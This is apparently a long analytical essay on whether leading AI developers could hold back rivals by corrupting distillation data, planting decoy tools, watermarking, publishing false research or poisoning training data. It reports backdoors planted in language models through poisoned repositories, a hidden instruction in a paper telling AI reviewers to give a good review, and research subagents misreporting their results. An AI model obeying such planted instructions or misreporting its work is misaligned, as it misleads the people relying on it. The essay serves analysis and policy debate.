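Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a student from a different model family, so the harm had to carry over to a model they hadn't designed it for. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the teacher could still get 70 per cent right while producing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's words more random could do the same damage, but only when it lowered the teacher's score to 20 per cent.

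In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, co-author Zico Kolter (2025) gave some milder results. He said that a student that would normally reach 62 per cent reached only about 45 per cent when the teacher was at about 80. To make the traces completely useless, the teacher would have to lose a quarter to a third of its accuracy, he said, and he called the method "not a practical approach yet".

In the example traces, the teacher at 82 per cent solves a problem about a girl saving for a wallet in clear steps, with odd slips such as "1000 minus 95" and a stray "Stingy Betty". At 71 per cent, it begins its answer to a question about a painter's sales by saying that its main role is to provide a kind of computer request, then solves the problem correctly. Near 28 per cent, it writes long stretches of repeated English and Chinese fragments. Kolter said some of the changes were too subtle to see,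 but he was sure people could filter the outputs.

Later work mostly tries to reduce the damage to readers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a method of rewriting traces that also improves the teacher, by as much as 34.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10 per cent on that test, close to random guessing. A cruder version that swapped 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of each trace, to make the changes harder for a rival to spot. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a correct final answer isn't enough, because customers also need reasoning they can read.

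### Further training can undo the damage

Most of these experiments test the student immediately after distillation. A serious rival would keep training, and Javaheri and colleagues found that this makes a large difference. They distilled small students from a teacher that used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level. All three settings hurt the students at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one that had learned from unaltered traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation.

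Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it made the teacher so bad that little was worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10 per cent loss would be too much for a company to accept in practice.

They suggest that the two kinds of training work well together because distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the correct attempts more common. A student that has learned bad habits from altered traces can lose them during reinforcement learning, provided it still produces good answers often enough for training to reward them.

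They tested a student model with only half a billion parameters on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The result may not hold for skills that are harder to grade, such as legal argument or research judgement, because a rival would have less feedback with which to correct its student. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) confirms that the initial damage can be large, reporting that the student's accuracy falls by about 40 per cent when the teacher's falls by about 20.

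Hiding reasoning traces may also help less than its popularity suggests. Javaheri and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, student models gained about as much from material based on summaries and final answers as from the full traces. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish report, describes an OpenAI experiment that points in a similar direction. One student model saw exact reasoning traces and another saw only what users see. The first usually did better after distillation, but after further training it stayed ahead only when it could use the most compute tested. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces can limit the spread of cyberattack skills.

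A follower can also check model outputs for alterations before it trains on them. The three security agencies say that Chinese distillers use sophisticated quality evaluation to detect defensive countermeasures. This is a far better check than the Soviet Union had for chips that failed after several months, because a laboratory can train a small student model on a sample and test it in days.

### The decoy tools in Claude Code

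Anthropic accidentally released the clearest evidence that a leading developer has prepared to spoil a rival's training data. On 31 March 2026 it published a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file containing the program's readable source code. Chaofan Shou noticed the file, and other programmers copied it before Anthropic withdrew the package.

The developer alex000kim described his findings in a blog post the same day. Claude Code can use *tools*, such as a command that opens a file, and each request includes definitions of the available ones. One piece of code instructs Anthropic's server to mix definitions of nonexistent tools with the real ones. The code's label for this is "anti-distillation". Anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model would also record the decoys, and the resulting model might learn to call tools that don't exist.

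The code shows that someone at Anthropic designed a planted flaw for rivals to copy, in the form of decoys, and put it into a released product. The code doesn't show how many users the decoys affected, because Anthropic could switch them on or off remotely with a *feature flag*, and there is no record in the code of how the flag was set, for whom or for how long. There is also no public evidence that a rival trained on the decoys or that its model became worse as a result. alex000kim thought the decoys were easy to avoid and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

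For the Farewell operation, historians have Weiss's claim of large effects but no flawed chip to examine, whereas the Claude Code leak revealed the planted flaw itself but no sign that it had any effect. The leak also made the secret public within hours, so any rival that had been collecting this traffic then knew what to look for.

A second mechanism in the same code returned summaries of some of the model's text instead of the full text. alex000kim found that it applied only to Anthropic's own staff. It would have withheld information from a rival without supplying anything false.

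### What the laboratories say they do

Five weeks before the leak, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during this collection, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

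Most of the defences in the post are meant to keep copyists out. Anthropic described software that recognises distillation, stricter checks on new accounts, and sharing information with other companies. It also said it was developing "model-level safeguards" to make outputs less useful for distillation without making things worse for legitimate customers. These could be shorter summaries or something like antidistillation sampling. The post doesn't mention false outputs or decoy tools.

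On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Distillers that disappear from Claude may have gone elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays claims from anonymous sources that Chinese laboratories moved from Claude to OpenAI's models,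 but no public evidence confirms them.

OpenAI's published defences are similar. In September, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that the company had stopped a campaign to make its models reproduce their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes training models against such requests, filtering, investigating suspicious accounts and restricting how customers can reuse reasoning data. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attacks that recovered reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54 to 0.2 per cent. The share that recovered reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, which also lists more measures. None of these measures involves false outputs.

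The laboratories publicly describe blocking and hiding, but this is weak evidence that they do nothing else. Altered outputs work best on a rival that doesn't expect them, so a laboratory that used them would have reason not to disclose it. Outsiders learned about the decoy tools only because of a mistake.

Anthropic once announced that it would secretly make its model less helpful, though for a different purpose. In the June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, it said that safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, such as how to design the hardware that trains them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the passage. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and said that they would be invisible to users, unlike its measures against distillation. It didn't say that the model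 would give false information, but a customer who received deliberately weak advice would have no way of knowing. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

### Watermarks and planted flaws

A developer can also change its model's word choices to find out who is copying it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a common kind of *watermark*, in which a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at every step and the model slightly favours one of them. If the groups are the same size, about 100 words in a 200-word ordinary text would come from the favoured group. The probability of getting 140 or more by chance is far below one in a million.

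Some of a watermark's pattern can survive distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) could detect that a model had trained on watermarked text even when that text made up only 5 per cent of the training data. A watermark can help a leader accuse a follower of training on its outputs, but it doesn't slow the follower down.

Watermarking and antidistillation sampling both add a number to each word's score before the model chooses the next word. Watermarking uses a secret key to pick which words to favour, regardless of their meaning or their effect on a student model trained on the output. Antidistillation sampling favours words that should make the student worse.

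Decoy tools could both reveal copying and damage the copy. If a rival's model tried to call a tool that existed only in Anthropic's decoys, that would be good evidence of copying, much as a made-up street on a map can expose a plagiarist. But the alex000kim post describes the decoys' purpose as polluting the training data, and a developer that only wanted to identify copying could use something less likely to break the copy.

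### Is it legitimate to alter outputs?

One argument for altering outputs concerns how some rivals obtain them. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded the Chinese campaigns as a breach of their terms of service. The companies also cite safety. A student model can learn a teacher model's capabilities without learning when to refuse, and Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, warns that malicious users could obtain powerful models without the original safeguards. Kolter said he preferred closed models to be ahead for at least a period, so that people can study their capabilities before anyone clones them.

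Distillers can get around blocking by opening new accounts. Anthropic says that when it bans one account, another takes its place, and it found one network running more than 20,000 accounts. A distiller that is deceived instead, and doesn't know it has been caught, has no reason to open a new account. The drawback, as with the Soviet officers whom Weiss wanted to leave in place, is that the rival keeps collecting whatever the leader hasn't altered.

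Unauthorised distillation is more common than the companies' language suggests. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, says distillation is standard industry practice and using closed models for it has long been a grey area. Ai2 itself distilled its open models partly from closed ones. A company that altered its models' outputs to slow Chinese competitors could also damage open research models whose developers publish all their work. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before imposing new restrictions.

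Honest customers have even more reason to object. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who wants a complete proof and a distiller who wants training data may send identical requests. Removing steps from the proof therefore hurts both. Anthropic says its filter mistakenly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but that could still be nearly one in 1,000. Customers whose requests are blocked know it and can complain or use another model, although Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests. Customers may put an altered answer into a product or a scientific paper without knowing it was altered.

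Researchers who test models for safety have the same problem. If they can't tell whether a strange answer is a real weakness of the model or something its developer added to mislead copyists, their results are less useful to everyone, including the developer. Willison objected to the hidden limits in Fable 5 largely because Anthropic would be silently corrupting answers to slow research that might conflict with its own goals.

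Visible blocking is much easier to justify than secret alteration, and watermarking is easier still if it doesn't make the text worse. Altering outputs for accounts that a company has firmly tied to a fraudulent network would harm few honest people. But the company would have to be very sure, and outsiders would have to trust it, because it can't tell them which accounts it is deceiving without also telling the rival.

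## Could an AI leader hold back its rivals by misleading them?

Altered outputs and decoy tools can only hurt a rival that trains on them. A leader could aim at all its rivals at once by publishing a false training method, claiming a breakthrough it hasn't made, or reporting that a promising idea failed. For this to keep rivals from catching up, five things have to be true:

1. Rivals rely on the leader's signals.
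2. The leader can make a false signal that passes their checks.
3. Rivals lose a lot by acting on it before they find the error.
4. The leader can bear what the deception costs it.
5. The added delay is long enough to help the leader towards a decisive strategic advantage.

They all have to be true of the same deception. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument would have only about a 17 per cent chance of holding. In practice they are linked. A claim that is hard to check will probably also take longer to expose, while a claim big enough to divert a whole laboratory will attract more people who want to test it.

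### How much rivals rely on the leader

OpenAI is an unusually clear example of a laboratory acting on news about a competitor. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company set its best model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. By its own account, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing because of hearsay.

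The hearsay did not lead OpenAI into a dead end, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI says it began the effort on 1 September, and it announced a solution to one of the problems a week later. Whether or not Anthropic had solved anything, the rumour pointed OpenAI towards a goal it could reach. A leader that wants to waste a rival's money by claiming a false success has to pick a goal it is confident the rival can't reach, and such predictions have often been wrong in AI.

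Chinese developers also learn from American ones, but nobody knows how much. Mahmood (2026) told a congressional committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Chinese models have been about seven months behind since 2023. He argued that independent invention would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, while distillation would naturally produce one. The gap does suggest that Chinese developers are following American ones, but they would also trail by a fairly constant amount if they learned from published papers or were always short of chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent and China's at 14. It also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any distillation campaign helps.

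Copying a leader's outputs also requires less trust than relying on its statements, because a developer that trains on Claude's answers can measure whether its own model has improved.

Some followers may not share the leader's goal. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on China, says that American companies are trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. If he is right, a false report of a breakthrough would probably divert another American laboratory more than a Chinese one.

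### What rivals can check cheaply

AI researchers can check many claims within days, by training a small model with a published method or by asking a released one questions. Outsiders also check public claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to an account reposted on SoylentNews, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems pushed back right away, explaining that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, and the heads of AI research at two competitors mocked them for it. A competitor would hardly have had time to change its plans in response to the claim.

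Claims about very large training runs are harder to test, which helps explain why the error in the 2020 scaling laws lasted two years. But a careful follower can test such a claim in steps, for example by trying a new method at a thousandth, a hundredth and then a tenth of its final budget. Together, the three tests use about 11 per cent of that budget. A planted flaw would get past them only if it stayed hidden until the last tenfold increase in scale.

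The leader would also have to know that the flaw appears there. It could pay for the failed run itself, which would be expensive, or it could use a failure it had already met in its own research, as the Americans did with the unstable nerve agent in Operation Shocker. An AI company whose method worked well in small models but stopped working at the largest scale could publish accurate results from the small models and leave out the rest.

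Rivals have the least evidence of what a model can do when it isn't public. Lohn gives the example of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that outsiders could not try. He says China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it can do.

### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results. The claims reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science.

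About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026). A proof that passes this check is valid even if the person who sent it is dishonest. In August, OpenAI had already published ten results, each with a formal proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) stresses that a machine can recheck these proofs. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem named in the title. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) adds that Lean can't determine whether a result is new or important.

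Anyone who uses the unverified results must either trust them or have experts spend a lot of time checking them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that the error spoiled an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised another 14. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

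Experts can't work through such a collection quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven of them relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). AI checkers are quicker but may be wrong. For Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". Someone competent still has to read the proof to determine whether it is wrong.

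A rival AI company cares less about the theorems than about the model that proved them. The verified proofs are good evidence that the model can do research-level mathematics, because nobody could fake hundreds of correct proofs of open problems. Rivals therefore learn that the goal is reachable, which helps them.

The amount of computing needed to match the release is less certain. OpenAI says the average published result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that it gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. If its failures took as long as its successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each success. A rival that budgeted for three hours per result would run out of money long before it matched the release.

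OpenAI published the number of attempts, so anyone can make this correction. A leader that wanted to mislead its rivals could have left that number out. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, and International Business Times reports that the company withheld the prompts. Without the prompts or the model, rivals can't test how much help the model needed.

Even a correct proof can support an overstated claim. Scientific American reports that experts found an earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model less new than it first appeared. The result's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first announcement.

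There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead its competitors. Information Age suggests a more ordinary motive, since evidence of an exceptionally clever model could help a company planning to go public.

### Hidden flaws and harmful flaws

A false signal that passes the early checks holds a follower back only if it does a lot of damage before the follower finds it. The most worrying evidence concerns *data poisoning*, planting harmful text where a developer will collect it for training. Mahmood describes a researcher who altered text in public code repositories, hoping AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the text gave its R1 model a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that let the researcher get around the model's safety rules. The operation cost almost nothing. Mahmood also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13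 billion parameters, and larger models did not require more documents.

A backdoor of this sort is hard to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, which is also why it doesn't slow the developer down. Poisoned data that made a model worse at everything would cause delay, but it would also lower the model's test scores and so alert the developer to a problem, though finding the cause might take weeks. Anyone who plants data to cause delay has to accept this higher risk of detection. The chips in the Farewell operation avoided it only because they were meant to work at first and fail later.

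Software can fail later too. A leader could plant a backdoor in a rival's model, wait until the rival had sold the model widely, and then reveal it. The rival might have to withdraw the product and retrain the model, losing customers and perhaps months, although its researchers would keep everything they had learned about training models.

An AI leader would also find it hard to surprise its rivals. Lohn assumes that Chinese developers have read the research on the 250 documents and noticed Anthropic's decoy tools in the leaked code.

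### Do research agents help the deceiver or the checker?

AI agents that plan and run their own experiments could make false research easier both to produce and to expose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, gave each to an agent, and asked each paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computing.

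The agents did all the engineering, including debugging crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither started over, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

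Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in this kind of research. Newer agents may do better.

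For now, the results suggest that AI agents are more useful for checking research than for faking it. Repeating a published experiment is mostly engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues note that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. A deceiver who wants to invent research has to judge what experts will find important and convincing, and the agents failed at this.

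A follower that handed whole projects to such agents would be vulnerable, though, because the agents abandoned good ideas on thin evidence. A leader might easily persuade them to drop an idea by falsely reporting that it had failed. This is the same error as ruling out glass in the battery example. AI reviewers might not catch it. In the study, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

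Deceivers can also attack an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a paper in a biomechanics journal with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any AI that read it to give a good review. The publisher retracted the paper. Careless use of AI also reduces readers' trust. By one count Retraction Watch reports, about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Followers who see this will probably believe less of what they read, which makes it harder for a leader to mislead them.

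### A conjecture about much more capable AI

A far more capable AI might be able to fabricate research that no follower could tell from the real thing, though no one has demonstrated this. The best argument for it is that such a system, unlike human forgers, could run the real experiments first, find a false conclusion that agrees with every test a follower has the resources to run, and then produce consistent data, code and follow-up papers to support it. It could also work out what a particular rival already hopes to find.

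People sometimes have trouble judging research even without such an opponent. After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of a preprint by one of its students. Readers who can't collect the data themselves may have to wait for someone with inside access to check it. They would have a similar problem with results from a computing cluster that only one company owns.

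There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. A follower can try a paper's method and see whether its own model improves, so it doesn't have to judge whether the paper is convincing. The leader could fabricate a claim that passes small tests, but it would also have to keep the follower from noticing when the method later failed at larger scale. A convincing fake also has to contain a lot of truth, as the CIA's plans for Iran did, and a follower with capable AI of its own would be better at separating the useful parts from the rest. A follower a few months behind would soon have AI as capable as the leader's was when the paper was written, and could use it to check the paper.

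A company would also have to train or instruct its best research system to produce convincing falsehoods, and then rely on the same system for its own research. Few companies would want to do this, because it would worsen the existing problem of systems misreporting their results. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught them only because it had been told to double-check.

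The conjecture is most plausible if the leader is so far ahead that its rivals' AI can't check its claims at all, but a leader that far ahead would also have the least need to deceive anyone.

### What it would cost the leader

Customers, partners and investors read the same announcements as rivals do, so a leader can't easily mislead only one of these groups. OpenAI's experience with mathematicians suggests how quickly partners can turn against a company, even when nobody has shown that it deceived anyone. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas for its Millennium Prize solution, which the company denies. Axios said the dispute raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the rushed announcement. After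 the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Staff are a bigger risk to the secret than outsiders. A company that publishes a false training method has to tell its own researchers, or some of them will use it. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people know, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any month of revealing the secret, through a leak, a mistake or a move to another company. The chance that it stays secret for six months is about 5 per cent. With ten people, it is about 55 per cent. A small planted flaw like the decoy tools is therefore easier to keep quiet than a false research programme, because fewer people need to know about it.

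The law forbids some of these deceptions but barely covers others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false training recipe. It might cover a false warning that a technique is dangerous, made to scare competitors away, if the warning concerned the company's own models. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Lohn notes that the law classes companies as large if their annual revenue is at least $500 million, and for a company at that threshold the fine would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

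Securities law is a more serious threat. In the United States it forbids false statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, even if the intended victim was a competitor. A company that falsely claimed a breakthrough while raising money would risk lawsuits from everyone who had bought shares. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims about a product, so knowingly selling wrong answers to customers would also be risky. Keeping quiet is usually legal unless a specific rule requires disclosure.

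In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Such evaluators could expose a false claim about what an unreleased model can do, if they could test the model and were free to publish their findings. They would be much less likely to notice a misleading detail in a research paper, or false outputs sent to a few suspicious accounts, because people who look for dangerous capabilities have no reason to check those things. Outside experts may also advise a company without vouching for its claims. OpenAI took advice on its October release from an independent panel of mathematicians, but according to International Business Times the panel has not endorsed the results. Even so, these arrangements add a few people who could expose an exaggeration.

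### What it would do to safety agreements

Companies and governments that compete in AI may also need to warn each other. Suppose a leader tells a rival that a certain training method produces dangerous behaviour. The rival thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of this. An honest leader would issue the warning in 90 per cent of the cases where the method was dangerous and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of the cases where it was safe. The rival should then be about 82 per cent sure that the method is dangerous:

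(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82 per cent

If the rival has learned that the leader also issues false warnings about half of the safe methods to slow others down, the same warning leaves it only 31 per cent sure that the method is dangerous. It may well go ahead, and an accident at its laboratory could harm everyone, including the leader.

The same problem affects promises to pause, reports of accidents and statements about how capable a model is. Rivals could still make agreements they can verify themselves, for example by inspecting data centres, but these are harder to negotiate than an exchange of information between parties that trust each other. For a leader that takes the risks of AI seriously, this is probably the largest drawback of deception, and the leaders of the Farewell operation hardly had to consider it.

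### Who has proposed sabotage

Governments can keep secrets better than companies, and they don't answer to shareholders. The Lieber Institute article on China's AI data, by the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully poison that data to slow China's progress. They think this probably wouldn't count as a use of force. It might still be an unlawful intervention in China's affairs if the aim were to dictate China's choices, so they would judge each case by the attacker's intent. They say they are "not advocating" such operations, only arguing that international law does not rule them out.

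*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses sabotage by followers to hold back a leader. It argues that if one state made a bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter every state from trying. A leader that used deception to pull further ahead could therefore provoke the more violent kind of sabotage, particularly if it also exaggerated how close it was to winning.

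Lohn proposes defensive measures, such as stricter security rules for AI companies, more sharing of information about attacks, and better enforcement of chip export limits. He does not recommend deceiving China. Mahmood tells the story of the poisoned DeepSeek model mainly as a warning to Americans. He asks what Chinese intelligence could do to American models if one person could do that to a Chinese company for almost nothing. The country with the most advanced models has the most to lose if poisoning becomes normal.

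### How long the delay might be

The added delay is s × T, where s is the extra share of effort that a follower diverts and T is the time before it finds the error. Estimates of the current lag vary with what people compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at about four months for open models in May 2026. Mahmood estimates seven months for Chinese models, and Lohn says about half a year. The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts.

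| Case | Extra effort diverted | Time until the error is found | Added delay | Lag of 4 months becomes | Lag of 7 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1 month | 0.05 months (about 1.5 days) | 4.05 months | 7.05 months |
| Middle | 20% | 3 months | 0.6 months (about 18 days) | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| High | 60% | 6 months | 3.6 months | 7.6 months | 10.6 months |

Most deceptions would probably fall between the low and middle cases. The high case requires the follower to commit more than half its effort to one claim and learn nothing useful from six months of trying. During that time the leader would probably release another model, and the follower could compare that model's price, speed and abilities with what the supposed method should have produced. Other laboratories would be trying the method too.

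The follower is most exposed if it has enough computing power for only one large training run at a time. If a false method spoiled a three-month run, it could lose all three months. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, so they have fewer runs to spare. But they have had years of practice at getting more out of each run, and a developer that watches a run closely can stop it as soon as progress falls behind what the smaller tests predicted.

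A leader with several rivals gains less than the table suggests. Suppose one follower is four months behind and another is five. A deception that delays the first by 3.6 months but doesn't fool the second extends the lead by only one month. To gain more, the leader would have to mislead both, and they may be watching different signals.

The leader should also subtract what it could have gained by staying silent. If silence would have slowed the follower by two months and a false method would slow it by two and a half, the lie gains the leader two extra weeks. The leader has to weigh those two weeks against the legal risk, the lost trust and the time its researchers spent preparing the deception instead of improving its models.

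Two weeks could still matter if AI systems did most AI research and each improvement quickly led to the next, because much more progress would happen in that time than it does today. The follower's checks would speed up too, but not equally. Its agents could read a paper and repeat the small experiments in minutes, but a test that needed a huge training run would still have to wait for chips. A false claim that only such a run could expose might then make a follower lose more progress than any error does now. For that to decide the race, the leader would have to plant the claim at the right moment, keep the deception secret from nearly everyone and already be close enough to dominance for a few weeks to make the difference.
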